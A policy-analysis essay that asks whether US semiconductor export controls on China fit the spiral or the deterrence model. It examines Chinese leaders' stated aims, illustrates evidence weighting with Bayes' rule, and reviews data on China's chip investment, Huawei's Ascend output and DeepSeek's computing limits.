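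A more ambitious claim is that denial will persuade Beijing that catching up is hopeless. Because China had begun building its own chip industry long before 2022, getting it to stop would be compellence. Beijing would have to believe that its factories would fail however much it was willing to spend, and that second-rate chips were not worth making. But denial makes homemade chips more valuable. Suppose a workable substitute is worth 2 to Beijing while it can still buy American chips, and 10 once it cannot. Even if the controls cut the chance of making the substitute from 80% to 40%, the expected value of trying rises from 1.6 to 4.

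Some of the controls' firmest defenders do not expect China to give up. Matthew Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser, writes in his chapter *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023) that export controls tend to delay a rival rather than deny it technology. Chhabra saw "next to no likelihood" of stopping China's drive to make its own chips. He wanted to protect the American lead during the few years when he expected AI to become transformative, which is an argument for brute force.

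Others hope that a China far behind would accept American terms, even if it kept trying to catch up. In June 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a healthy lead would give the United States time to make its AI safe, and that Washington could then negotiate international safety rules from a position of strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) objects that he did not explain clearly how this would work. The United States would have to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without China starting a war to prevent it. It would then have to intimidate Beijing into accepting the rules, or disarm China and overthrow its government with tolerable losses.

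Another claim is that the threat of further cuts restrains China. This is deterrence by punishment, and of the four claims it is the closest to what Schelling meant by a threat. Washington keeps supplying something China values and makes clear what would end the supply. Pottinger proposed a version of this to deter an invasion of Taiwan. He would block the tools and parts China could use to build a dominant chip industry but let most finished chips through, so that Chinese leaders would still have imports to lose in a war. He expected only a modest effect, since chips were unlikely to be a primary factor in any decision to invade.

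The threat to withhold chips can work only if China keeps buying many of them from abroad and Washington is willing to accept its own companies' losses if it ends the sales. Beijing must also believe that aggression would end the sales and that restraint would keep them going. Leaks and policy reversals weaken both beliefs. Each peacetime cut also leaves Washington with less to withhold later, so complete denial would give up this kind of deterrence.

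The remaining claim, that refusing concessions prevents new demands, is the central warning of the deterrence model. It holds only if Beijing believes that its own pressure produced a chip sale. Schelling described how a prohibition can wear away without any open challenge. A child whose parents forbid swimming dips his feet, then stands in the shallows, then wades out a little, and no single step seems worth a fight. Nvidia tested American limits in a similar way by designing chips just below each one, but Nvidia is an American company, so Beijing would have learned little from this about whether Chinese threats work.

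### Two readings outside the models

China may have chosen its course before 2022, in which case the controls changed little. According to Pottinger, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued guidelines in 2014 for building the world's dominant chip industry by 2030. Chinese factories were to meet 70% of the country's demand by 2025. An American think tank estimated in 2017 that Beijing had earmarked $160 billion in subsidies. In December 2022, two months after the first broad controls, Reuters reported plans for roughly another $150 billion. The 2017 estimate makes it less obvious that the controls provoked the later plans, although the two sums may cover different periods and kinds of support.

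The strength of this third reading depends on the starting date. Chhabra said that "the shot was fired" during Trump's first term, when Washington acted against ZTE and Huawei, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment. He argued that from then on Beijing considered it a bad bet to depend on the United States for advanced technology. If he is right, the 2022 controls may have added little, but only because earlier American pressure had already provoked the response that the spiral model predicts. The 2014 guidelines came before the action against either company, so they are better evidence of a plan that American pressure did not cause.

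A fourth reading is that each side now deters the other. The United States can withhold chips and tools, and China can withhold goods that American industry needs. Xi Jinping said in 2020 that China should make foreign production chains depend on it more, to form a "deterrent capability" against anyone who would cut off its supplies. Pottinger replies that Beijing also uses such dependence offensively. He says it has restricted trade with countries including Australia, Japan, Norway and South Korea to change their laws or policies.

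Such a standoff could be stable as long as both sides would lose more from a new round of cuts than they would gain. However, each is trying to escape its own dependence while preserving or deepening the other's. Pottinger recommends this to Washington almost as plainly as Xi recommends it to China. If one side succeeds, it will have little to fear from the other. Evidence of mutual deterrence would also be of little help in identifying Beijing's motives, because two states can deter each other whether they are frightened or ambitious.

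### What each reading predicts

No school of thought has published an agreed list of predictions about chips, so the entries below are inferences from the logic of each reading. A trend break is a change in behavior that follows an event and that the earlier trend does not explain. Counter-coercion is China's use of economic measures to impose costs on the United States or its partners in response to American pressure.

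| | Spiral model | Deterrence model | Course set before 2022 | Mutual deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip investment** | A trend break upward after controls tighten | High from the start; falls only if success looks hopeless | Follows earlier plans, with no trend break | Goes first to the gaps that an American cutoff would expose |
| **Retaliation** | Grows with each tightening and draws a harsher American reply | Fades when Washington stands firm; grows when it gives way | Follows wider quarrels more than chip rules | Sharp at first, then a truce once each side has shown what it can withhold |
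| **Response to easing** | China relaxes its own measures and buys chips | China takes the chips and demands more | China buys what it needs and keeps replacing imports | China eases in return, and strikes back if Washington reverses itself |
| **AI ambition** | Rises as China fears a decisive American lead | High already; shrinks if the frontier looks out of reach | Keeps to goals that Beijing published in 2017 | No clear prediction |
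| **Military risk** | Rises as Beijing comes to fear falling further behind | Falls while the army lacks computing power | Changes little because of chips | Stays low while both sides have much to lose |

The readings differ most over easing. Retaliation is harder to interpret than it looks in the table. Schaub points out that some governments act abroad mainly to influence foreigners, while others do it to hold together their support at home. Chinese leaders might answer an American rule just as quickly to look strong to their own public as to get Washington to repeal it.

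Chhabra asks where China would be today without the controls. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe a China without them, and much of the available evidence is consistent with every interpretation. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) finds that the controls made AI development in China costlier and less certain, and that developers adapted. For its V3 and R1 models, the Chinese company DeepSeek relied on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market to comply with earlier American limits. Engineers short of chips would learn to use them efficiently whether their government was acting out of fear or ambition.

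### Illustration: how much does a new chip fund prove?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how little such observations are worth. For the spiral and deterrence models alone, it is:

P(spiral | evidence) = P(evidence | spiral) × P(spiral) ÷ [P(evidence | spiral) × P(spiral) + P(evidence | deterrence) × P(deterrence)]

The vertical bar means "given", so P(evidence | spiral) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the spiral model is right. Statisticians call this a likelihood. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not estimates about China.

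Suppose the spiral model is right in 50 of 100 possible worlds and the deterrence model is right in the other 50. After new American controls, China announces a large chip fund in 45 of the spiral worlds (90%) and 40 of the deterrence worlds (80%). The spiral model is right in 45 of these 85 worlds, so the announcement raises its probability only from 50% to about 53%.

Now suppose instead that Washington eases its controls, and China drops some of its own measures and asks for nothing more. If this happens in 60% of the spiral worlds and 20% of the deterrence worlds, 30 worlds and 10 remain, and the probability that the spiral model is right rises to 75%. This evidence is stronger because it is three times as likely under the spiral model as under the deterrence model, while the chip fund was only 1.125 times as likely. It would take about ten independent pieces of evidence as weak as the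 chip fund to equal this one. Ten factories built under a single government plan would not count as ten pieces, because they all result from the same decision.

The stronger evidence is less decisive once we add the third reading, that China set its course earlier. We give this reading, the spiral model and the deterrence model a one-third chance each. A China that cared little about the controls might also react calmly to easing, so we put the likelihood of a calm reaction under the third reading at 0.5. After a calm reaction, the spiral model has a probability of 46%, the third reading 38% and the deterrence model 15%. The reaction is still strong evidence against the deterrence model, but it does little to show that fear of the controls was driving China.

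People who apply the rule should set the likelihoods before they look at what China did. Schaub quotes a warning that an imaginative analyst can explain any action as a rational choice. An analyst who already favors one model can easily decide afterward that it predicted the outcome.

Peace is especially weak evidence of deterrence. Schaub notes that an effort to deter can be pointless, or even provocative, if the adversary never intended to act. Suppose the risk of an attack on Taiwan would be 4% a year without chip denial, and someone thinks denial is equally likely to lower it to 2% or to have no effect. Four years without an attack should raise their confidence that denial lowers the risk from 50% to only 52%, even though halving the risk of war would be very valuable.

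## What do Chinese leaders want, and how do they read the controls?

Both models depend on what China's leaders want, and scholars who study the same speeches disagree about it. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan argue that China's aims are old and limited. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, argues that Beijing plans to displace the United States as the world's leading state by 2049. John Mearsheimer, a theorist of great-power politics, puts little weight on speeches because he thinks any country as strong as China would try to dominate its region.

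### Limited aims or a plan to displace the United States

Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, used computer-assisted text analysis on 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi Jinping. They chose sources that carry authority in China: speeches by senior officials, the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, and Qiushi, the party's magazine for setting out its latest policies. They focused on the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West" and "no intention to replace the United States". They concluded that China is a status quo power whose leaders worry more about challenges at home than about threats or expansion abroad. Its foreign concerns are its borders, sovereignty (over Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang) and trade. Almost all of these concerns go back at least to the Qing dynasty in the nineteenth century.

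Their best argument is that China's claims have not grown with its power. If states want more as they grow stronger, China should have added claims as its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023. Kang and his co-authors find that its claims have instead either stayed the same or moved toward settlement.

*Great Changes Unseen in a Century* (Doshi 2021) traces a different phrase, the one in its title, to conversations about Western decline after the 2008 financial crisis. The phrase then largely disappeared from official language until January 2017, when the senior diplomat Yang Jiechi used a version of it a week before Trump's first inauguration. Xi used it before China's ambassadors at the end of that year. Doshi infers from the timing that Beijing adjusts its strategy to its estimate of American strength. In his account, China kept quiet and tried to blunt American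 influence when the United States looked overwhelming after the Soviet collapse. After 2008 it began to build its own order in Asia, and since 2017 it has tried to do so worldwide. A 2017 editorial by the state news agency Xinhua predicted that China would return "to the top of the world" by 2050.

Xi's words are vaguer. He spoke of China moving closer to the center of the world stage and of a more even "balance of forces", which Doshi reads as a euphemism for American decline. The bluntest passages come from academics, Xinhua and a pseudonymous article on a party journal's website. These writers may know what the leaders think or may be guessing at what the leaders like to hear.

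Counting mentions of the United States by name misses many of Beijing's attacks on it, because Beijing usually uses euphemisms. Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall made this point in one of the four letters about the Kang article published as *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues 2026). Anyone can repeat Kang's counts, but the counts may leave out allusions that every party official would understand. Doshi catches these allusions, but his conclusions depend heavily on his own judgment in recognizing them.

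The letters also argue, more narrowly, that even if Beijing's goals have not changed, it now acts more often and takes more risks, as its clashes with neighbors show. This criticism is harder to answer. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?*, a newsletter post defending the Kang article, asks whether growing power has widened the range of issues over which Beijing will use coercion, or has only made it enforce its old claims harder. The difference matters a good deal to Washington, even if a neighbor whose islet China claims may not care about it. If Beijing is only enforcing old claims harder, the military danger from Chinese AI is greatest around Taiwan and a few disputed seas and borders. Coercion over a wider range of issues would give many more countries a reason to want China short of chips.

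### Dominance as a way to be safe

Mearsheimer (2021), in *The Inevitable Rivalry*, starts from the absence of a world government, as Jervis does, but concludes that a state is safest as the only great power in its region. The United States achieved this in the Western Hemisphere by about 1900. It then helped stop imperial Germany, imperial Japan, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union from doing the same elsewhere. He expects China to imitate the United States, and thinks it would do so even if it were a democracy.

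Mearsheimer also points to specific Chinese aims: Taiwan, islands that Japan holds, most of the South China Sea, and a border with India on terms that suit Beijing. Kang lists much the same aims but takes them as a sign of restraint because they are few and old. Mearsheimer calls them revisionist because China can achieve them only at other countries' expense.

Mearsheimer's argument fits neither the spiral model nor the deterrence model. He argues that fear makes China seek dominance, so its leaders could be sincerely frightened and still want to push the United States out of Asia. Reassurance would not help much, since no American president can promise what later ones will intend. Firmness would not change China's aim either, though it might keep China too weak to achieve it. Mearsheimer believes that strict technology controls would have worked especially well in the 1990s, when Chinese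 companies mainly copied Western products. By 2021 he thought it was too late to do much about China's rise. On this view, the 2022 controls are a use of brute force that came some thirty years late.

The theory describes what China will attempt over decades, but it predicts very little about how Beijing will respond to a particular chip rule. It can also make matters worse if officials act on it. Scobell and He warn in *Half right, all wrong* that judging a rival by its capabilities while ignoring its intentions encourages both sides to assume the worst.

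Taiwan makes it difficult to call China a pure security seeker, even on Kang's evidence. Kang and his co-authors count the island among the places that the rest of the region agrees are Chinese, but Beijing does not govern it and reserves the right to take it by force. That aim makes China revisionist about Taiwan. Its leaders also worry about staying in power. China therefore looks most like Glaser's state that is both greedy and insecure, although its greed may not extend beyond Taiwan. Chip denial could then both frighten Beijing and weaken its army, so evidence of one effect is not evidence against the other.

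### Held by the throat, before and after October 2022

Chinese leaders worried about foreign control of their technology well before the first broad chip rules. In his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016), Xi called it "our greatest hidden danger". He said a company that relied on foreign suppliers for critical components was like a house built on someone else's foundation, which might collapse at the first blow. He added that China would not close its door to the world. In a strategy outline that same year, the State Council acknowledged that certain key technologies were "under others' control", according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Safeguard technological security*.

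In April 2018 Washington barred the telecommunications company ZTE from buying American technology. One expert China Daily consulted that month cited the ban to argue that China had to develop core technologies to control its own destiny. In May, Xi listed high-end microchips among the country's bottlenecks in a speech that the party later published as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science* (2021). He warned that China could not always buy core technologies when it needed them.

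A common Chinese expression for this predicament, *qia bozi*, means gripping someone by the neck. In June 2021 Denis Simon, a professor of Chinese business, wrote in East Asia Forum that the Chinese government likened American restrictions to a "choke hold" and had apparently identified 35 "stranglehold" technologies. He thought Chinese leaders had turned to self-reliance because they felt "backed into a corner". As evidence he noted that, before the trade war, China had largely dropped Mao-era self-reliance in the 1980s, and that even its 2006 plan for "indigenous innovation" kept strong links with foreign science and business.

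The controls of October 2022 therefore cannot have created the fear of a cutoff. But Simon's account suggests that earlier American measures made it worse, as Tarun Chhabra also argued. The statements of 2016 are harder to attribute to American pressure. Dependence can be alarming even when the supplier is friendly, and China spent $415 billion on imported chips in 2022, more than on imported crude oil (Nordin 2023, *EU-U.S. Convergence on China Chip Sanctions*).

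After the October rules, Chinese authorities held emergency meetings with leaders of the chip industry. Officials accused Washington of abusing export controls to preserve its "technological hegemony", and China opened a dispute at the World Trade Organization. On March 6, 2023, Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" that had brought severe challenges to China's development. Wong, Zhai and Areddy (2023), in *China's Xi Jinping Takes Rare Direct Aim at U.S. in Speech*, called this unusual, because Xi had generally avoided criticizing the United States directly in public. Chinese leaders had tended to complain about "certain countries" instead. China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, soon repeated the charge. By December the state newspaper Global Times, in *How US vilifies China's chip progress with cognitive warfare tricks?*,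 was accusing the United States of psychological manipulation to contain China's rise and maintain American hegemony.

Xi's diagnosis in 2023 was much the same as in 2016, but he now named whom he blamed. This break in tone is hard to attribute to the chip controls alone. The speech came five months after them, but Xi was talking about a longer period. According to NDTV, he said that the past five years had brought a new set of hurdles. Those years included the trade war and the measures against Huawei as well as the chip controls.

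### The problem of cheap talk

Political scientists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker gives up nothing by making it, so that a liar could make it as easily as an honest person. A frightened government and an ambitious one that hoped to get the chips would both protest against being denied them, so a protest alone doesn't show which kind of government is making it.

The debate over China's aims has the same difficulty. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that Kang's data show only "what China says it wants". Kang and his co-authors concede that they cannot know whether the stated goals are empty, but reply that the words are at least what Beijing wants its own people to believe. The newsletter Pekingnology adds that a government suffers politically if it contradicts what it has taught in schools and on the nightly news. Gruffydd-Jones still sees a problem, because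 leaders need not believe what they teach. One reader of the newsletter noted that imperial Japan spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" against Western imperialism, and that other powers also denied wanting dominance while they acquired it. The reader suspected that Chinese official language would look much the same whether or not Beijing wanted hegemony.

That seems right about the general talk of peace. The argument from what schools teach is also weakest for Taiwan, where war is most likely. Beijing teaches its citizens that China is peaceful and that Taiwan is Chinese, so it could present an attack on the island as consistent with both lessons.

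Comparing what officials tell different audiences helps a little. Xi spoke of containment in March 2023 to political advisers from the business world. The China Project's *Editor's note for March 7, 2023* took the speech mainly as a message to entrepreneurs that they were welcome but had to work with the party. The state-run China Daily's English report, *Xi reaffirms support for private sector* (Xu 2023), led with his promises to private companies. A Council on Foreign Relations commentary noted that Xi was blaming Washington for many of Beijing's problems. Any leader whose country's businesses are struggling has a motive to blame foreigners, whether or not their policy frightens him.

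Chinese leaders took a softer tone abroad. In November 2022 Xi invited the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to Beijing and urged cooperation instead of "decoupling", while Chinese diplomats tried to keep the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan from joining the American controls. In November 2026 China's Commerce Ministry complained that the new American rule on remote access undermined market rules and disrupted global semiconductor supply chains, according to *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026). Malaysia or Brazil, which the rule also affected, could have made the same complaint, and the ministry probably worded it partly with that in mind.

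Brookings (2021), a Washington think tank, compared such statements to foreigners with domestic ones. Chinese representatives complained to foreigners that restrictions on Huawei violated market principles and free trade. In 2019, the official Chen Zhaoxiong told Chinese industry executives that the country had to "seize the commanding heights of technological competition", a more ambitious message. Xi's words about a hidden danger suggest that Chinese leaders also sounded at least as anxious at home as abroad. They would probably have sounded calmer at home if their fear were a pose for foreigners.

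Xi's May 2018 speech to scientists is especially useful because the party did not publish it for almost three years, so it could not have served as a public complaint to Washington in that time. The party may have edited the text before releasing it, and Xi was trying to rouse his listeners. Still, he had little reason to invent a shortage of chips for people who knew the subject. He also told them that China should become the world's main center of science. The speech is good evidence that he was worried about chips and wanted China to lead in science before October 2022, but it does not show which mattered more to him.

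Technological ambition does not make a state revisionist either. Jake Sullivan wanted the largest possible American lead in advanced chips, and few Americans would conclude that he wanted to take something from another country. Supporting the deterrence model requires evidence of what Beijing would do with a lead, which statements about winning a technology race do not provide.

### Illustration: what an order to buy Chinese chips reveals

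Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than speeches. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) lists several recent Chinese instructions. Data center operators had to buy more than half of their chips, and chip factories half of their tools, from Chinese producers. Officials reportedly told AI laboratories to run finished models (inference) on Chinese chips. As of June 2026, the Chinese government had not approved imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, although Washington allowed their sale. Because Chinese AI chips were scarcer and weaker than Nvidia's, the companies had to give up computing power to comply.

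Such an order works like an insurance premium, and the size of the premium is some evidence of the buyer's fears. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator has $100 million to spend. American chips would give it 100 units of computing power and Chinese chips 60, so splitting the money equally gives it 80, which is 20 fewer than buying only American chips. If Washington stops sales before delivery, the operator gets a refund for the American chips and has only the 30 units from the Chinese ones.

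| | Sales continue | Washington stops sales |
|---|---|---|
| **Buy only American chips** | 100 | 0 |
| **Buy half from each country** | 80 | 30 |

If q is the probability of a cutoff, buying only American chips is worth 100(1 − q), and splitting the order is worth 80(1 − q) + 30q. Splitting is better when q exceeds 40%. A government that cared only about computing power would not split the order unless it thought a cutoff was fairly likely.

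But Beijing also wants a chip industry. If it values the boost to Chinese producers at 10 units, whether or not sales stop, splitting becomes worthwhile once q exceeds 20%. At 20 units, splitting is worthwhile even with almost no risk of a cutoff. The order would then prove that Beijing was serious about self-reliance, but not that it was afraid. To infer fear from the order, an analyst has to know how much Beijing wants the industry for its own sake, which is disputed.

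Bresnick believes China has both motives. Chinese companies try to get the best American chips for now, while the state pays for substitutes because Washington could restrict access at any time. He thinks a temporary relaxation of the controls does not change that expectation. Huo Jianguo, a former head of a Chinese trade research academy, made a similar point to Global Times in November 2026, saying the United States "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". If most officials think like Huo, a single round of chip sales is a poor test of whether reassurance works, because they will expect the sales to end.

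### Other Chinese readings

Some Chinese commentary on the controls has also found fault with China. In a range of pieces that ChinaTalk translated in early 2023, People's Daily and some other writers stressed containment or saw reasons for confidence, and some were reminded of the Opium Wars. But one criticism was that "wolf-warrior" thinking, or combative nationalism, had misled China's own semiconductor industry. Someone who holds that view can dislike the American rules and still think that China's boasting made its position worse.

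Chinese experts also see the controls as an opportunity for Chinese chipmakers. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, told Global Times that Chinese processors could already handle much of the computing needed to run AI models, and that developers who adapted their software to these processors would weaken Nvidia's hold on the market. Global Times is a state newspaper, so it has an obvious reason to print claims that could convince Washington the controls will backfire. Chen's other remarks are more persuasive because they acknowledge China's difficulties. He estimated that the Nvidia chips already in the country could sustain companies' current operations for six to twelve months, and that training the next generation of leading models would be much harder.

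According to Nordin, many large Chinese technology companies had preferred American chips to second-tier Chinese ones, whatever the government wanted. Once they could no longer rely on buying them, they had to join the government's drive for self-sufficiency. The controls therefore removed a source of resistance to what Xi already wanted. Glaser thought the two models neglect this kind of shift inside a rival country.

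Much of the expert discussion in China is about how to design policy. *Research on the Evolution and Countermeasures of International Technology Export Controls* (He, Li and Tang, 2024) recommends a better framework for controlling technology exports, more capacity for strategic breakthroughs and a healthier environment for Chinese innovation. In a November 2025 study of Chinese-language sources, the French think tank Institut Montaigne found that Chinese participants in this debate focus more on how well their own government's policies promote self-reliance, resilience and, eventually, industrial dominance than on whether the United States can slow China. This supports the view that China had set its course before 2022, although by 2025 Chinese experts had lived with the controls for three years and may have stopped arguing about them.

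Washington and Beijing can also disagree about who moved first. Washington greatly expanded its export controls on September 29, 2025, and many Americans saw China's response as disproportionate. The trade scholar Cui Fan began his account with that expansion, as Geopolitechs reported in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. This disagreement fits the spiral model, but it would also arise if Beijing had been waiting for an excuse.

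Experiments can isolate the effect of American pressure better than speeches can, though only on ordinary citizens. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China on American trade barriers. The barriers consistently reduced respondents' support for trade, and parallel experiments found the same effect on support for technology cooperation. An experiment in Argentina also supported the finding, which suggests that the reaction is not peculiar to China. The reaction came partly from a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular.

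The experiments make it harder to tell whether Chinese leaders denounce containment out of fear or for domestic political reasons. If American pressure makes the public want to hit back, a leader can gain support by denouncing containment whether or not he fears it, and may find it politically hard to stop once Washington offers to sell chips again. However, the experiments did not measure what Xi believes, and Chinese citizens do not write export rules.

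## Did the controls slow China's chip and computing build-up, or speed it up?

China seems to have tried harder to make its own chips since October 2022, as the spiral model predicts. It also seems to have had less computing power than it would have had without the controls, as the deterrence model requires. But much of the extra effort began with American measures in 2018 and 2019, and stockpiles shielded Chinese companies from some of the controls until about 2026.

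### The drive before 2022

The Chinese government called for self-sufficiency in chips in a 2006 science plan. It committed large sums to the goal in 2014 by setting up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund". In September 2015 it published a technical roadmap for Made in China 2025, its plan to upgrade manufacturing. Gregory Allen lists the roadmap's targets in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Chinese toolmakers were to supply half the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometer production by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometer production by 2025. They were to build their own extreme ultraviolet lithography machines before 2030.

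These plans predate the modern chip controls, but the old sliding scale already kept the newest chipmaking tools from China, so Chinese planners knew foreign suppliers could refuse to sell to them.

In April 2018 Washington cut off ZTE, which Allen judges made a "massive impression" on Chinese political and business leaders. The central government told local governments to do everything they could to promote chips. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American technology from YMTC's production. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared future ones, and acting on that fear is the kind of behavior the spiral model describes.

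Washington put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019 and added SMIC, China's most advanced contract chipmaker, in December 2020. Five months after the Huawei listing, Beijing launched a second Big Fund, which raised 204 billion yuan, up from about 139 billion for the first. A third, in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (some $47 billion). Fund size grew by about 8% a year between the first and second funds, and 12% a year between the second and third. This is a mild acceleration, but three funds are too few to establish a trend. These totals also exclude most local subsidies, tax breaks and cheap land. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone, the year before the broad controls.

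### A rush for foreign tools, then a turn to Chinese ones

At first the controls appeared to cut China's supplies. China imported $2.3 billion of chipmaking machinery in November 2022, 40% less than a year earlier (Edwards, 2022, *China's Imports of Chip Manufacturing Equipment Fell 40%*). In the first half of 2023, machinery imports were still down 23% and chip imports were down 22%, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Tech Sanctions Against China Are Starting to Bite Hard*.

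Chinese companies then bought many more chipmaking tools. Imports of these tools reached $4.3 billion in October 2023, an 80% rise that Evertiq's *China's chip tool imports rise 80% ahead of US restrictions* attributed to stockpiling. By July 2024, the heads of the Dutch toolmakers ASML and ASM were telling investors that their Chinese customers had struggled to "digest" what they had bought. Allen takes this as a sign that many of the machines had not yet been installed.

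In *Throwing sand in the chips*, European Commission economists Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) tried to isolate the controls' effect on trade. Using monthly data from January 2017 to August 2024, they compared exports to China of the products Washington had restricted with exports of other products and exports to other destinations. American chip exports to China fell 21% relative to that comparison group. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose 66%, or about $11 billion a year. The European Union's rose 139% and Japan's rose 65%.

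The economists found no significant change in American equipment exports, but *The Trade Effects of the US Export Control Regulations* (Hayakawa 2024) found a significant fall in data ending in September 2023. Both studies found that American chip exports fell. The trade categories also mix restricted tools with unrestricted ones, so part of the increase in European and Japanese exports may be older machines that China wanted anyway. Still, the result suggests that controls with gaps can add to a rival's factories for a while, because buyers who expect to lose a supplier next year have reason to order this year.

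Chinese toolmakers gained market share later. Allen estimated that they supplied 9.6% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, and cited another estimate of 15%. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a CSIS paper by Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell, puts their share at 10–15% in the years before the controls, so it had barely changed a year after October 2022. According to the paper, it then reached 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025. These figures may not all measure the same thing, and the share would rise even with flat Chinese sales if customers bought fewer foreign tools after stockpiling them. But a jump this large probably includes a good deal of real substitution of Chinese tools for foreign ones.

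Shivakumar and his co-authors say the 2025 figure beat the Made in China 2025 target of 30%. But the 2015 roadmap set that target for 20- to 14-nanometer equipment, and they think the recent gains probably reflect sales to factories making older kinds of chip. Chinese factories met about 30% of the country's demand for chips in 2025, far short of China's better-known target of 70%.

### Huawei's phone and its AI chips

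In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometer processor made by SMIC. The rules of October 2022 were supposed to stop Chinese factories from advancing at that level. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported that Beijing cited Huawei's new phones as evidence that China was out-innovating the controls, while American officials and experts saw them as evidence that the controls were working. SMIC could make the chip without extreme ultraviolet machines, which supports Beijing's view, but TSMC had been mass-producing 7-nanometer chips since 2018, which supports the American one.

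Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 of them in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates 1.5 million for 2026. Output on this scale would have been hard to foresee from the state of Chinese AI chips in 2022, but many of the early Ascends were only partly Chinese. SemiAnalysis believed that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million Ascend dies, the silicon that does the computing, made by TSMC in Taiwan. Huawei reportedly obtained about 2 million of them through shell companies, according to CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*.

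The 2026 figure is also uncertain. Gulf News' earlier *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei's plans were for up to 1.6 million dies, some already in inventory. The leading Ascend chips contain two dies each, so that would make about 800,000 chips.

SMIC has expanded quickly. SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nanometers and below at 45,000 silicon wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SemiAnalysis also calculated that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of those monthly wafers to make millions of Ascend dies a month.

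Private Chinese companies now make or buy domestic chips in large numbers. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of its own AI processors, and at least nine Chinese designers have passed 10,000 in shipments or orders. Cambricon is aiming for 500,000 in 2026, although Tom's Hardware notes that it has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers. The market research firm TrendForce projects that Chinese suppliers will have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* projects a much higher share, 90%. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects those two companies to dominate.

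These shares are a poor measure of what customers prefer, because American rules keep out Nvidia's best products and Beijing discourages purchases of the rest. The sales still matter, because they fund the next generation of chips and give Huawei's engineers customers who will find the faults in the current one.

### What the controls have cost China

Epoch AI's estimates show Huawei much further behind Nvidia in computing power than in number of chips. Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 are equal to about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips are equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei will thus produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6% even at the end of the range most favorable to Huawei. These figures are based on the chips' rated performance, and the gap in practice is probably wider because Nvidia's software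 is more mature.

China's computing gap with the United States is smaller than Huawei's gap with Nvidia, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese companies also use other domestic chips, imported chips and data centers abroad. Rhodium Group compares the two countries' total computing power, so its projection is the better guide to the national gap. It projects that the United States will have 3 to 17 times as much as China in 2030.

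High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it, enough for 1–2 million Ascend chips, before Washington restricted exports in December 2024. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About half of Huawei's chips for that year use slower memory instead, which suits processing a user's request but is a handicap when the model generates its answer. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

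Even the supply of Chinese-made memory is in doubt. Epoch AI assumes there will be enough for about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making this memory in volume, and that Huawei was shipping it without naming a source. Either Huawei has a supplier that outsiders have missed, or its real output is lower or more dependent on smuggling than Epoch AI's central estimate assumes.

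SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC does on a comparable process, according to Tom's Hardware. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from blank wafer to finished package, compared with three months for similar work at TSMC. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC has to print its finest circuits in several passes, which is slow and adds defects. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built such a machine from parts of old ASML models, but Epoch AI does not expect Chinese versions to be ready for production until after 2030.

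DeepSeek has spoken openly about how the chip shortage limits it. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a July 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk that money had never been the company's problem and that the ban on advanced chips was. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek conceded that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had received less training computation. A company gains little by telling customers that its product is worse, so this admission is more credible than an official's complaint about containment. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

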